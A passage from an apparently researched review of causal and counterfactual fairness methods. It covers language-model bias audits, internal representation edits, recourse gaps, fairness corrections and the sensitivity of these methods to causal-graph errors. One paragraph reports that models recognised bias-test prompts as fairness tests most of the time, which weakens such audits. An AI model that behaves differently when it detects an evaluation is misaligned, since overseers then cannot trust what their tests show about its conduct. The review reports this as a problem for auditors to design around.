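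Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less sensitivity to wording. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Two rewordings of the hiring instructions seemed to reverse the racial difference, but the Black and white names in that part of the test had appeared on different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, an apparent effect of −0.32 rating points shrank to −0.01. Their result does not contradict that of Karvonen and Marks, who added realistic detail about an employer, because Vohra and Ravikiran reworded short instructions instead.

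They also found effects unrelated to race or gender. Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic one. A tester who always listed the white candidate first could mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

Another problem is that the models often identified the requests as tests of bias. When four applications differed only in the candidates' names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used sets of applications that differed in quality, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models then mentioned a fairness test in only 2% of their answers. Real applicants also differ in quality,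 so these rankings are better evidence of how a model will treat them.

### Tracing the effect inside a model

A paired prompt shows that a signal changes the output but not how it does so. *Causal mediation analysis* looks for the answer in the model's own calculations. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) treats parts of the network as mediators. These include neurons, which are single computing units, and attention heads, which pass information between words. For the prompts "The technician told the customer that she" and the same sentence ending in "he", a basic version of the method works as follows:

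1. Run the "he" prompt and store the value that each component computes.
2. Run the "she" prompt, but replace one component's value with the stored value from the "he" run.
3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary "she" run. The difference is the effect that travels through that component.

This is a nested counterfactual like the ones used to define indirect effects. Nobody can observe one for a person, because a life can't be rerun, but a tester can observe one for a model by running the program again. The tester also knows the causal graph, because the program specifies which components feed into which.

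A more drastic test removes the model's internal distinction between groups and checks whether the bias disappears. At each layer, or stage of processing, a language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these vectors over prompts about Black people and over prompts about white people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u of length 1. They then edited every vector v:

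v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 3 and −1, the edit moves every vector to position 1 along u without changing its components perpendicular to u. They did the same for gender.

Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from short artificial scenarios and applied the edit to four open models as they judged real résumés. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. The edit also reduced a gap that appeared when race could be inferred only from a candidate's college, such as the historically Black Howard University. Most of the bias therefore seems to have depended on these directions. However, the directions may represent more than race and gender, since they include anything else that differed on average between the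 two sets of prompts. The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

A difference in how a model internally represents two groups does not always affect its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white-sounding names and 27.13% of those with Black-sounding names. Yet its internal vectors for the two groups moved further apart through almost all of its 48 layers and came back together only in the last layer.

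Tripathy and Buckmann greatly magnified the average difference between the groups' vectors and added it to those for 32 approved applicants with white-sounding names. In some middle layers, this turned almost every approval into a denial. Shifting the vectors for rejected applicants with Black-sounding names in the opposite direction produced few approvals. Qwen2.5 14B had the opposite asymmetry, with the largest effect on approved applicants with Black-sounding names. Llama 3.1 8B gave no reliable result.

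To check that the effect was about race, the researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors changed far fewer decisions but were also much shorter, so the check does not fully separate the effect of race from the effect of a larger disturbance. The main result is also limited because turning nearly all the approvals into denials took a change 40 times as large as the layer's natural difference between the groups. The experiment shows that the model's internal information about race could affect its decisions, but under ordinary conditions the groups' approval rates were almost equal.

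### Comparing similar people across groups

Counterfactual audits of tabular data need a causal graph of how people's attributes affect one another, and auditors may not have one they trust. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) replace the counterfactual version of a person with a real person from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar financial features, such as income and debt. They do not claim that this match shows what would have happened to the first person had they belonged to the other group.

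Popoola and Sheppard's test compares both the decisions and the reasons for them, which they measure by estimating how much each feature contributed to the output. On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with gender as the protected attribute, an ordinary neural network gave about 68% of people the same decision as their match but for different reasons. For another 24%, both the decision and the reasons differed. Popoola and Sheppard then applied Hardt and colleagues' method for equalising error rates between groups. The share with the same decision but different reasons rose to about 92%, so the adjustment made the decisions match, but the reasons still differed for about as many people as before.

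Some of this difference may not reflect bias, because matched people can still differ in features outside the financial list. A model that treats both groups alike will then give those features different weight for each person.

A model can also pass a matching test without being counterfactually fair, or fail one despite being counterfactually fair. The tax classifier that flags incomes below 0.75 gives the same result to any two people with equal incomes, so it passes a test that matches on income, even though half the people in the table would have been classified differently if their protected attribute had been different. The earlier predictor that recovers U from a test score X = A + U is counterfactually fair but fails a test that matches on the score. Matching on a feature treats any effect of the protected attribute on that feature as acceptable, and matching on the recorded outcome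 treats any bias in that outcome as acceptable.

### What each group must change to win approval

Another kind of test keeps the protected attribute fixed and identifies what else a rejected applicant would have to change to be approved. It uses counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have been approved with 2,000 less debt". The *recourse gap* is the difference between groups in the average size of these changes.

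Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600, which includes half of the men and half of the women. The rejected men have scores of 580 and 590, while the rejected women have scores of 500 and 540. Demographic parity holds, but the rejected men need 15 more points on average and the rejected women need 80, a recourse gap of 65 points.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) describes a related test of what kind of change an applicant needs to be approved. The test finds such a change, then uses a second classifier to predict the applicant's sex or race from the altered record. The prediction changed much more often for women and non-white applicants than for men and white applicants, which means their records had to look more like the other group's to succeed. This is a warning sign but not proof of discrimination. If men in the data have higher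 incomes, any increase in a woman's income makes her record look more like a man's, even if the lender is right to consider income.

Developers might hope that a model with fair predictions would also have a small recourse gap. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, found that this does not follow. They generated 3,357 counterfactual explanations for three types of model on five datasets about credit and income. They measured the burden on the disadvantaged group as

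B = max(0, average change needed in the disadvantaged group − average change needed in the advantaged group),

where the change is a distance between the original and altered records on a scale from 0 to 1.

Reweighting, a common correction, gives some training records more influence than others to balance the groups' outcomes. On a dataset of home-equity loans, where the groups were people with short and long credit histories, it achieved equality of opportunity for one type of model, lowering the ratio of the groups' approval rates among good borrowers from 1.33 to 1.00. But across the five datasets, reweighting raised the average burden from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Another correction, which adds or removes training records near the decision boundary, gave smaller gaps than the uncorrected models in how many features people had to change and how far the change took them past the threshold. The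 differences between corrections on those two measures were not statistically significant.

The burden rises by about 60% under reweighting but remains close to 1% of the largest possible distance. The formula also counts a gap in favour of the disadvantaged group as zero, so random gaps do not cancel out, and the average burden would be above zero even if the groups were equal. Each test has at most 50 rejected people per group, so random gaps could account for part of the figures.

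The size of the gap also depends on how the explanations are generated. Cavus and Yardimci tested one method that finds the most similar person whom the model approved and another that can construct new records. The first method produced significantly larger burdens for the disadvantaged groups, possibly because fewer approved people were similar to them. A lender that advises rejected applicants should therefore measure the gap with the same method it uses to produce the advice.

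## Reducing bias through the data, the training or the outputs

If an audit finds that a protected attribute improperly influences a model, the developer can change the data before training, change the objective minimised in training, or adjust the finished model's outputs. FairLearning, an early correction, trains a new predictor on inferred background variables. Later methods let the developer keep the ordinary features. They differ in how much causal knowledge they need and in whether the developer must know the race or sex of every new applicant.

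### Adapting the records

*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) replaces each feature that A might affect with the value the person would have had in a baseline group, A = 0, whereas the Level 1 predictors of Kusner and colleagues drop all such features. The developer supplies the records, a causal graph and a list of resolving variables, which are the descendants of A whose group differences she accepts. The method estimates the rest from the data and returns adapted records, and she can train any ordinary model on them.

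The method keeps each person's rank. Suppose that a lender uses education and salary to predict repayment, that sex affects both, and that men are the baseline. A woman has 14 years of education, which is more than 60% of women have, and earns 30,000, which is more than 70% of women with the same education earn.

1. **Education.** Find the level that exceeds that of 60% of men, say 15 years, and give her that value.
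2. **Salary.** Find the salary that exceeds that of 70% of men with 15 years of education, say 36,000, and give her that value.
3. **Outcome.** In the training data, adapt the record of whether she repaid in the same way.

If education is a resolving variable, she keeps her 14 years, and her new salary comes from men with 14 years of education.

The third step prevents a resolving variable from bringing the bias back. For example, a resolving variable might differ between the groups but have no effect on repayment. If the developer adapted the features but kept the original outcomes, those outcomes would still contain the effect of sex. A regression would then use the resolving variable as a substitute for sex and reproduce part of the gap.

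The method assumes that a person would have the same rank in either group, which cannot be tested with data. If this assumption is false, the adapted records may be wrong for individuals, but the adapted features still have the same distribution in both groups. Any predictor trained on them therefore satisfies demographic parity if there are no resolving variables. This guarantee requires accurate estimates, a correct graph without hidden confounders, and a protected attribute that has no causes in the graph.

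Ranks are ambiguous when many people share a value. In the department model from the admissions example, 50% of women and 30% of men apply to the arts. The method moves a random 40% of the women who applied to the arts into the sciences, which leaves 30% of all women in the arts, the same share as men. Two women with identical records can therefore receive different predictions.

The choice of baseline also affects the predictions. Plečko and Meinshausen adapted the Florida court records with white defendants as the baseline, which lowered one non-white man's count of prior offences from 8 to 5 and another's from 20 to 11. With non-white defendants as the baseline, the predictor would forecast more reoffending. A developer who wants to favour neither baseline can adapt the data to each in turn and average the two predicted probabilities.

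Plečko and Meinshausen compared their method with four others on the court records and on the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. On Adult, no other method had both higher accuracy and a smaller gap between men's and women's predictions. On the court records, only reweighting did slightly better on both. These tests measured demographic parity, so they do not show whether the individual counterfactual values were right. The Adult data also did not fit the assumed graph, because the women in the sample were younger than the men and more often Black. Plečko and Meinshausen had to keep only white people and match the sexes by age, which left 26,052 of 48,842 records.

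### Correcting a sequence of decisions

Bias is harder to correct in repeated decisions about the same person, because A can affect the data for each decision both directly and through the data for the previous one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, study a 12-week programme for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, a reinforcement-learning algorithm used a patient's reported pain and opioid use to choose a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute call with a counsellor. Reinforcement learning looks for a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time. According to research that Wang and colleagues cite, Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. The algorithm could therefore give them less time with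 counsellors.

Wang and colleagues estimate what each patient would have reported in every group, and use the full list of values as the policy's input. Suppose that average reported pain in the first week is 6 in group 0 and 4 in group 1. A patient in group 1 who reports 5 is one point above her group's average, so she would have reported 7 in group 0. Suppose also that, after a short call, a regression predicts the next week's pain as 3 + 0.5 × (last week's pain) − A. If she reports 5 again, the calculation for the second week is:

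1. Her predicted pain is 3 + 2.5 − 1 = 4.5, so her background variable is 0.5.
2. In group 0, her predicted pain would have been 3 + 3.5 = 6.5. Adding 0.5 gives 7.
3. The policy receives the pair (7, 5).

A patient in group 0 with the same background variables would produce the same pair, so the policy would treat the two patients alike.

The calculation assumes that background variables add to the reported values, as in the Level 3 models of Kusner and colleagues. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the choice of call and the patient's later reports. The second assumption holds in this programme because the algorithm chose calls using only recorded information.

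*PyCFRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a software library and tests it on artificial data for 500 people over ten steps. In the table, value is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The last column is the estimated share of decisions that would change if the person's group changed.

| Policy | Value | Decisions that would change |
|---|---|---|
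| Random choice | −1.444 | 0% |
| Trained on all variables | 8.606 | 40.7% |
| Trained without the protected attribute | 8.588 | 44.6% |
| Trained on preprocessed data | 7.358 | 4.2% |

Preprocessing removed about 90% of the unfairness and reduced the reward by about 15%. Simply withholding the protected attribute made the policy slightly less fair. The remaining 4.2% comes from errors in estimating how the data change from step to step. Artificial data cannot show whether the additive assumption is reasonable for real patients.

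### Adding a penalty to the training

A developer can also keep the original records and change the quantity that training minimises. For each person i, she generates a counterfactual record x_i^cf and trains the model f to minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + λ (1/n) Σ |f(x_i) − f(x_i^cf)|.

The first term is the average prediction error. The second is the average difference between the prediction for a person and the prediction for their counterfactual, weighted by λ. Constraints on proxies, such as those of Kilbertus and colleagues, also apply during training.

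The earlier example of graduates' careers shows what λ does. Suppose that the outcome is Y = U + ηA, that the groups are of equal size, and that the predictor is U + bA plus a constant. Changing a person's group changes their prediction by b. If we square this difference to simplify the algebra, training minimises

(η − b)²/4 + λb²,

and the solution is b = η/(1 + 4λ).

| Weight λ | Effect of group on the prediction | Added mean squared error |
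|---|---|---|
| 0 | η | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5η | 0.0625η² |
| 1 | 0.2η | 0.16η² |
| Very large | Close to 0 | Close to 0.25η² |

Halving the effect reduces accuracy only a quarter as much as removing it. The accuracy loss in the last row matches the minimum that Zhou and colleagues derived for perfect fairness.

Penalizing the gap between the groups' average predictions would not require counterfactual records. But Plečko and Bareinboim prove that forcing this gap to zero in training is almost never enough to control the causal effects behind it, because the direct, indirect and spurious effects can cancel out. In the earlier linear example, where these effects were −2, −3 and −1.5, a model could close the gap by changing the direct effect to +4.5 and leaving the other two unchanged.

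The penalty's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of the counterfactual records. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* describes neural networks that learn the counterfactual distribution of A's descendants, and gives theoretical guarantees for a penalty based on them. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* summarises another option, which is to convert the real and counterfactual records into internal representations and train the predictor on their average. Swapping the two records does not change the average, so the prediction is the same in both worlds and no penalty is needed.

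*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty in settings where several organisations, such as a bank and an employer, hold different facts about the same people. The method does not require a causal graph. Statistical tests flag features that may depend on the protected attribute, and people then decide which are acceptable mediators and which are forbidden proxies. The system generates a counterfactual record by changing only the acceptable mediators.

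On the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, these changes altered 0.09% of the model's decisions, compared with 0.68% to 1.56% for four other corrections. The model was 72.2% accurate, 1.3 points below the most accurate alternative. But the counterfactual records leave the proxies unchanged, so a low rate does not rule out their influence. The accuracy is also modest. Since 70% of the borrowers in this dataset are good risks, a model that approved everyone would be 70% accurate and would never change a decision.

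### Aligning predictions at each level of ability

Retraining may be impossible if another company owns the model. The optimal-transport method of Generali Lince and colleagues adjusts the predictions of a trained regression model (one that predicts a number). It needs each person's group and an estimate of a latent variable V, such as a student's ability, but not recorded outcomes.

Generali Lince and colleagues assume that V is independent of A and that a student's record and group determine it exactly. Since their counterfactuals keep V and redraw the random noise, counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity at each level of V. The method achieves this approximately as follows:

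1. Divide V into intervals and assign each student to one.
2. Find the student's rank, which is the share of her own group in that interval whose predictions are no higher than hers.
3. Find the prediction at that rank in every group, and output the average, weighted by group size.

Suppose that, at one level of ability, the median predicted grade is 3.2 in one group and 2.8 in another of equal size. The median student in each group then receives 3.0. As a formula, for a student with ability v,

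f_fair(x, a) = Σ_{a′} w_{a′} Q_{v,a′}(F_{v,a}(f(x, a))).

F converts a prediction into a rank within the student's group, Q converts a rank back into a prediction, and w is a group's share of the population. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change. Here it gives the fair predictor with the smallest mean squared distance from the best unconstrained one.

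Narrow intervals contain students of more similar ability, but fewer of them. Generali Lince and colleagues calculate the number of intervals that balances these two sources of error. If predictions are bounded and their distribution changes smoothly with ability, the remaining unfairness is, with high probability, at most a constant times (log n / n)^(1/3), where n is the number of people used for the adjustment. Halving this limit takes somewhat more than eight times as many people. They also prove that no method can guarantee that the mean squared error of its estimate of the ideal fair predictor shrinks faster than n^(−1/3).

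A developer can accept some unfairness in return for accuracy by mixing the original prediction f with the fair prediction f_fair, using √α f + (1 − √α) f_fair. In the ideal case, the mixture keeps a share α of the original unfairness. With α = 0.25, the output is halfway between the two predictions, and the added squared error is a quarter of what full fairness would add. The penalty in the graduates' example gave the same trade-off because this measure of unfairness is a squared distance.

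On the law-school data, a related method that matches the groups' overall distributions without accounting for ability was about as accurate as this one, but it left 8.8% of the unconstrained predictor's unfairness, compared with 0.9% for this one.

Those results used ability estimates from a causal model like that of Kusner and colleagues. When Generali Lince and colleagues inferred ability with a neural network instead, the error was only 0.2% above the unconstrained predictor's, but 20% of the unfairness and 77% of the overall difference between Black and white students' predictions remained. If inferred ability were independent of race, equal distributions of predictions at every level of ability would produce equal distributions overall. The large remaining difference suggests that the network's estimate of ability contained information about race, so the method preserved racial differences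 as if they were differences in ability.

### Averaging over the protected attribute

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a simpler way to adjust a trained classifier. They run each record through the model once with each value of A, and average the two probabilities:

g(x) = ½[f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)].

If a lender's model gives a woman a 0.6 probability of repaying and would give 0.7 to a man with an otherwise identical record, averaging the two predictions gives both 0.65. This method requires no causal graph or retraining.

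Arévalo and Oliva tested it on the Adult, Florida and German credit datasets, with sex, race and age (divided at 25) as the protected attributes. They used logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost; the last two combine many decision trees. The table shows the accuracy and the gap, in percentage points, between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Dataset and model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
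|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 18.7 | 11.6 | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Adult, random forest | 19.3 | 18.4 | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| Adult, XGBoost | 18.5 | 16.5 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Florida, logistic regression | 23.6 | 16.3 | 66.6% | 66.5% |
| Florida, random forest | 18.3 | 13.4 | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Florida, XGBoost | 18.2 | 14.1 | 66.2% | 65.6% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 10.7 | 5.1 | 74.2% | 73.8% |
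| German credit, random forest | 6.0 | 4.3 | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 7.0 | 4.1 | 74.8% | 74.9% |

The gap shrank by 5% to 53% in every case, and accuracy never fell by more than about 0.6 points. On the Florida data, Hardt and colleagues' method for equalising error rates reduced the gaps to about 3 points but lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

The first row of the table is doubtful because its three gaps cannot all come from the same model with the same decision threshold. In logistic regression, changing A from 0 to 1 moves everyone's probability in the same direction. After averaging, each group's rate of positive predictions must therefore lie between its rates with the true and switched values of A, so the gap between the groups must also lie between the gaps in those two cases. Arévalo and Oliva report gaps of 18.7 points with the true values and 17.8 with the switched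 values, but 11.6 after averaging.

Even when the calculation is right, the method removes only part of A's influence. The average g(x) is a function of x alone, so changing the entry for A cannot change it. But if A affects x, a full counterfactual replaces x with some other value x′, and the output changes by g(x′) − g(x). For a linear model f(x, a) = βx + γa, the average is

g(x) = βx + γ/2.

If moving from group 0 to group 1 raises x by δ, the original prediction changes by βδ + γ and the averaged prediction changes by βδ. Averaging removes the direct effect, γ, but keeps the effect through x.

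Averaging can make a fair model unfair. In the red-car example, the insurer's fair prediction was X − 2A, and averaging turns it into X − 1. Changing a driver's race changes X by two points, so it now changes the prediction by two points. The predictions had the same distribution in both groups before averaging, but now the group means differ by two points. Arévalo and Oliva are therefore wrong that the method can only reduce disparities.

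They also state that the remaining gap in error rates is at most half the average difference between f(x, 0) and f(x, 1). This limit is zero for a model that does not use A, yet a tax classifier that uses only income can still have different error rates for locals and immigrants.

The method removes the predictions' direct dependence on A and changes each one by exactly half the difference between the model's two outputs. It guarantees demographic parity only if the other features are independent of A, and Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that this is not true of these three datasets.

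Averaging has one advantage over training without A. Suppose Y = X + ηA, with η positive, and X tends to be higher in group 1. A regression on X alone gives X too much weight, because X partly stands in for A. A regression on both X and A gives X its correct weight of 1, and averaging its predictions over A then gives X + η/2.

Averaging over full counterfactual records avoids the problem with A's descendants. Zhou and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor takes the best unconstrained predictions for a person's real record and all their counterfactual records, and averages them. In the red-car example, both predictions are U, so the average is also U. The method needs a model that can generate the counterfactual records.

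### Retraining and access to the protected attribute

The corrections compare as follows:

| Correction | Causal knowledge needed | Requires retraining | Requires A for each new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair data adaptation | Graph, and equal ranks across groups | Usually | Yes |
| Sequential preprocessing | Additive model of each step | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual penalty | A way to generate counterfactual records | Yes | No |
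| Optimal-transport regression | An estimate of the latent variable | No | Yes |
| Averaging over full counterfactuals | A way to generate counterfactual records | No | Yes |
| CAFP | None | No | No |

Fair data adaptation can also work without retraining. Plečko and Meinshausen allow a developer to apply a model trained on the original records to adapted ones, so she could keep an existing model and adapt only the records it is applied to.

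CAFP is the only correction here that works without retraining the model or knowing each new person's protected attribute (A), although the model must accept A as an input. It is also the only one designed to remove just the direct effect of A. Most of the others, like FairLearning, need A to interpret features that mean different things in different groups.

A counterfactual penalty lets the developer leave A out of the model's inputs, but doing so can make a fair model much less accurate. In the red-car example, a linear predictor bX changes by 2b when a driver's race changes, so it is counterfactually fair only if b is zero. It then predicts the same accident rate for everyone. The predictor X − 2A, which uses race as an input, is both fair and exact.

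## What must be known about the causal graph, and what errors in it do

Most of these corrections depend on causal knowledge, and so do audits that generate full counterfactual records. Some methods need only a small part of the causal graph and others need the equations as well, though researchers often describe the requirement as knowing the true graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) states that existing methods for counterfactual fairness assume this knowledge, and the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* found that most causal definitions of fairness rely on it.

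### Four kinds of causal knowledge

An analyst may need to know which variables the protected attribute A affects, which arrows make up the paths she is evaluating, whether there are hidden confounders, and which equation determines each variable.

| Method | Descendants of A | Arrows on the routes | No hidden confounders | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing only the attribute in a model's input | No | No | No | No |
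| Predictor built from non-descendants | Yes | No | No | No |
| Direct, indirect and spurious effects in the standard fairness model | Yes | Only between groups of variables | Yes, between groups | No |
| Effects along chosen routes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Full counterfactual records, as in FairLearning or a switch-rate audit | Yes | Usually | Yes, between A and the features | Yes |

Hidden confounders do not make a predictor built from non-descendants of A unfair, because an unrecorded common cause of two features adds no arrow from A to either of them.

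An analyst who judges mediators such as department and test scores separately needs to know the causal arrows between them. If one variable lies on both an allowed and a forbidden path, the analyst also needs to know the structural equations.

Full counterfactual records always require equations, but some mistakes about arrows are harmless. If every equation is linear and A has no causes in common with the features, changing a person's group shifts each feature by the difference between the groups' averages, whichever features cause which. For example, if race has arrows to both prior convictions and the severity of the charge, reversing the arrow between those two features leaves the counterfactual records the same. Mistakes about the arrows that leave A are much more serious.

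### How one wrong arrow changes the verdict

In the tax example, the equation I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U assumes that nationality affects income. Suppose instead that it has no effect, and that family wealth, C, affects both. Wealthy families find it easier to obtain citizenship for their children, and their children earn more. To keep the numbers simple, let every child of a wealthy family (C = 1) be a local and every other child (C = 0) be an immigrant:

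N = C,  I = 0.5 + 0.2C + U.

Bob's record now implies that C = 1 and U = 0.2. Setting his nationality to immigrant changes neither value, so his income stays at 0.9. The table compares the two models for the classifier that ignores nationality and flags incomes below 0.75.

| | Nationality affects income | Family wealth affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Average income of locals and immigrants | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.5 |
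| Bob's income as an immigrant | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Classifier flags Bob as an immigrant | Yes | No |
| Switch rate for Bob and the nine others | 50% | 0% |
| A predictor built from non-descendants may use income | No | Yes |

If the tax authority did not record family wealth, both models would produce exactly the same data. An auditor who wrongly left out the arrow from nationality to income would pass a classifier that treats half of these people differently because of their nationality. If she wrongly included it, she would fail a counterfactually fair classifier, and a developer might discard or adjust income for no reason. (Sensitivity analysis can show how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to change a verdict.)

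The choice also matters if the auditor permits some effects and forbids others, because the same income gap counts toward the indirect effect in one model and the spurious effect in the other.

Valério and colleagues showed how much a single restriction on the graph can matter, using artificial data on a protected attribute and two features. When they let an algorithm propose graphs with no arrow pointing into the attribute, a logistic regression had an average positive switch rate of 58%. When they allowed such arrows but ruled out an arrow from the attribute to one of the features, the average fell to 0.4%. Across the proposed graphs, the rate ranged from about 50% to 67% under the first restriction and from 0% to 7% under the second. An auditor could therefore have concluded with apparent confidence that the model was biased or that it was not, depending on the restriction used.

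### What data can reveal about a graph

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from data, but the number of possible graphs grows quickly with the number of variables. Valério and colleagues note that three variables allow 25 causal graphs and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸.

Many algorithms narrow the choice of causal graph by looking for *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among people with the same value of the third, knowing one gives no information about the other.

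Suppose that nationality affects occupation, that occupation affects income, and that the causal graph has no other arrows. Half of the population are locals and half are immigrants. Skilled jobs go to 80% of locals and 20% of immigrants, and high incomes go to 80% of skilled workers and 20% of everyone else. Then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of locals have high incomes, compared with 32% of immigrants. Among people with the same occupation, nationality and income are independent.

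Three different graphs can produce exactly these figures:

| Graph | Effect of being a local on the chance of a high income |
|---|---|
| Nationality → occupation → income | 36 percentage points |
| Nationality ← occupation ← income | 0 |
| Nationality ← occupation → income | 0 |

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are *Markov equivalent* and form a Markov equivalence class. The graph nationality → occupation ← income is not in the same class as nationality → occupation → income. It would make nationality and income independent in the whole population but associated among people with the same occupation, so data could rule it out.

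A *completed partially directed acyclic graph*, or CPDAG, represents a class of graphs in one diagram. An edge is drawn as an arrow if it has the same direction in every graph in the class, and as a plain line if its direction varies. The CPDAG for this example is nationality — occupation — income, which has no arrows. Many discovery algorithms return a CPDAG, and more data of the same kind would not turn its lines into arrows.

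Outside knowledge can rule out some graphs. If the analyst knows that neither occupation nor income affects nationality, only the graph with the 36-point effect remains. Zuo and colleagues use such knowledge to build predictors from partly directed graphs.

Even a CPDAG is reliable only under further assumptions. The algorithm Valério and colleagues used requires faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and no selection bias. They acknowledge that real data often violate at least one of these conditions. Some algorithms can direct every arrow by also assuming a particular form for the equations, but they may choose the wrong directions if that assumption is false.

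An experiment could settle the direction of an arrow, if anyone could run it, but would still leave the equations open. Silva gives an example, which we can adapt to Bob. Let

I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_N,

where each person has one background value as a local, U₁, and another as an immigrant, U₀. Both follow the same normal distribution with mean 0, and their correlation is ρ.

If ρ is 1, the two values are equal and we have the original equation, so Bob's income as an immigrant is 0.7. If ρ is 0.5, his U₁ of 0.2 implies an expected U₀ of 0.1, so his expected income as an immigrant is 0.6. If Bob were an immigrant, a classifier that flags incomes below 0.65 would not flag him in the first model but probably would in the second.

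Whether a predictor is counterfactually fair can depend on ρ, which even an experiment that assigned nationality at random could not determine. For example, a predictor that subtracts 0.2 from every local's income satisfies demographic parity for any ρ, but is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. Infinitely many sets of equations fit any given observational or experimental data, so Kusner and colleagues recommend treating even equations that have passed every available test as conjectures, and revising them if new data contradict them.

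### How much discovery algorithms disagree

Causal discovery algorithms can return different graphs from the same data because they make different assumptions or search in different ways. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) found that even slight differences between graphs can change conclusions about discrimination.

In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared the graphs produced by four causal discovery algorithms with one they drew with a medical expert. The data described 299 patients with heart failure, and the expert graph linked 27 of the 78 pairs of variables. The table does not account for the direction of the links.

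| Algorithm | Approach | Expert's links found, out of 27 | Links not in the expert graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Tests for conditional independence | 7 | 4 |
| FCI | Similar tests, but allows hidden common causes | 7 | 4 |
| GES | Searches for the graph with the best statistical score | 6 | 1 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | Assumes linear equations with non-Gaussian noise | 10 | 3 |

Every algorithm found fewer than 40% of the expert's links. The algorithms may have been right about some of the others, because the benchmark relies on one expert and published research, and it contains loops, which a causal graph cannot have. Weak effects are also hard to detect in data on 299 patients.

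Nagesh and colleagues then estimated how gender affected the risk of death. The direct effect was −6.9 percentage points under the expert graph and +3.2 under the FCI graph, and the indirect effect was −4.5 and +5.0, respectively. These reversals are weak evidence because the standard deviations under the expert graph exceeded 39 points, and neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero.

The change in the variables' roles is more informative. Only ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was a mediator in both graphs. Every other covariate contributed to the indirect effect under the expert graph and to the spurious effect under the FCI graph. An auditor who forbids indirect effects and permits spurious ones would therefore object to different variables depending on the graph.

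In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran PC, FCI and GES on the Adult income data and looked for directed paths to income from race, sex, age and marital status. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and indirect paths through variables such as marital status and weekly hours. GES also found a direct path from sex, but no directed path from race. The only fully directed path in the FCI graph began at marital status.

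They call a path between two variables *absent* if the algorithm's graph contains no directed route between them, and *unresolved* if the graph does not determine the direction of a link on the route. Neither result shows that race has no effect on income. The absence of a path depends on the algorithm's assumptions and on which variables the data include, and the Adult dataset does not record inherited wealth or access to education. An unresolved path leaves open whether there is an effect.

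Zanna and colleagues do not claim that the three graphs are equally credible. The graphs differ partly because FCI is designed to allow for hidden common causes and so leaves more links undirected. An analyst could rule out some directions without an algorithm, because a person's salary cannot cause their sex or race.

Better data may reduce uncertainty about the graph's arrows and hidden confounders, but not about which routes are acceptable. Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors record both kinds of uncertainty on a "Causal Card", which classifies each finding as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. They have not yet tested whether such cards affect institutions' decisions.

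Disagreement about a graph can also affect practical advice. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that GES left two links undirected in the Adult data, which allows up to four graphs. They fitted linear equations to two of the graphs, generated artificial data from each, and tested how dropping features from a logistic regression changed the equality-of-opportunity gap. With an arrow from gender to occupation, the gap sometimes grew by as much as 0.15 and sometimes shrank by as much as 0.13, but it shrank every time when the arrow was reversed.

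The direction of the arrow cannot explain this result by itself, because Markov-equivalent graphs can produce identical data. The linear equations probably described the same data differently in the two graphs, so the advice depended on the fitted model.

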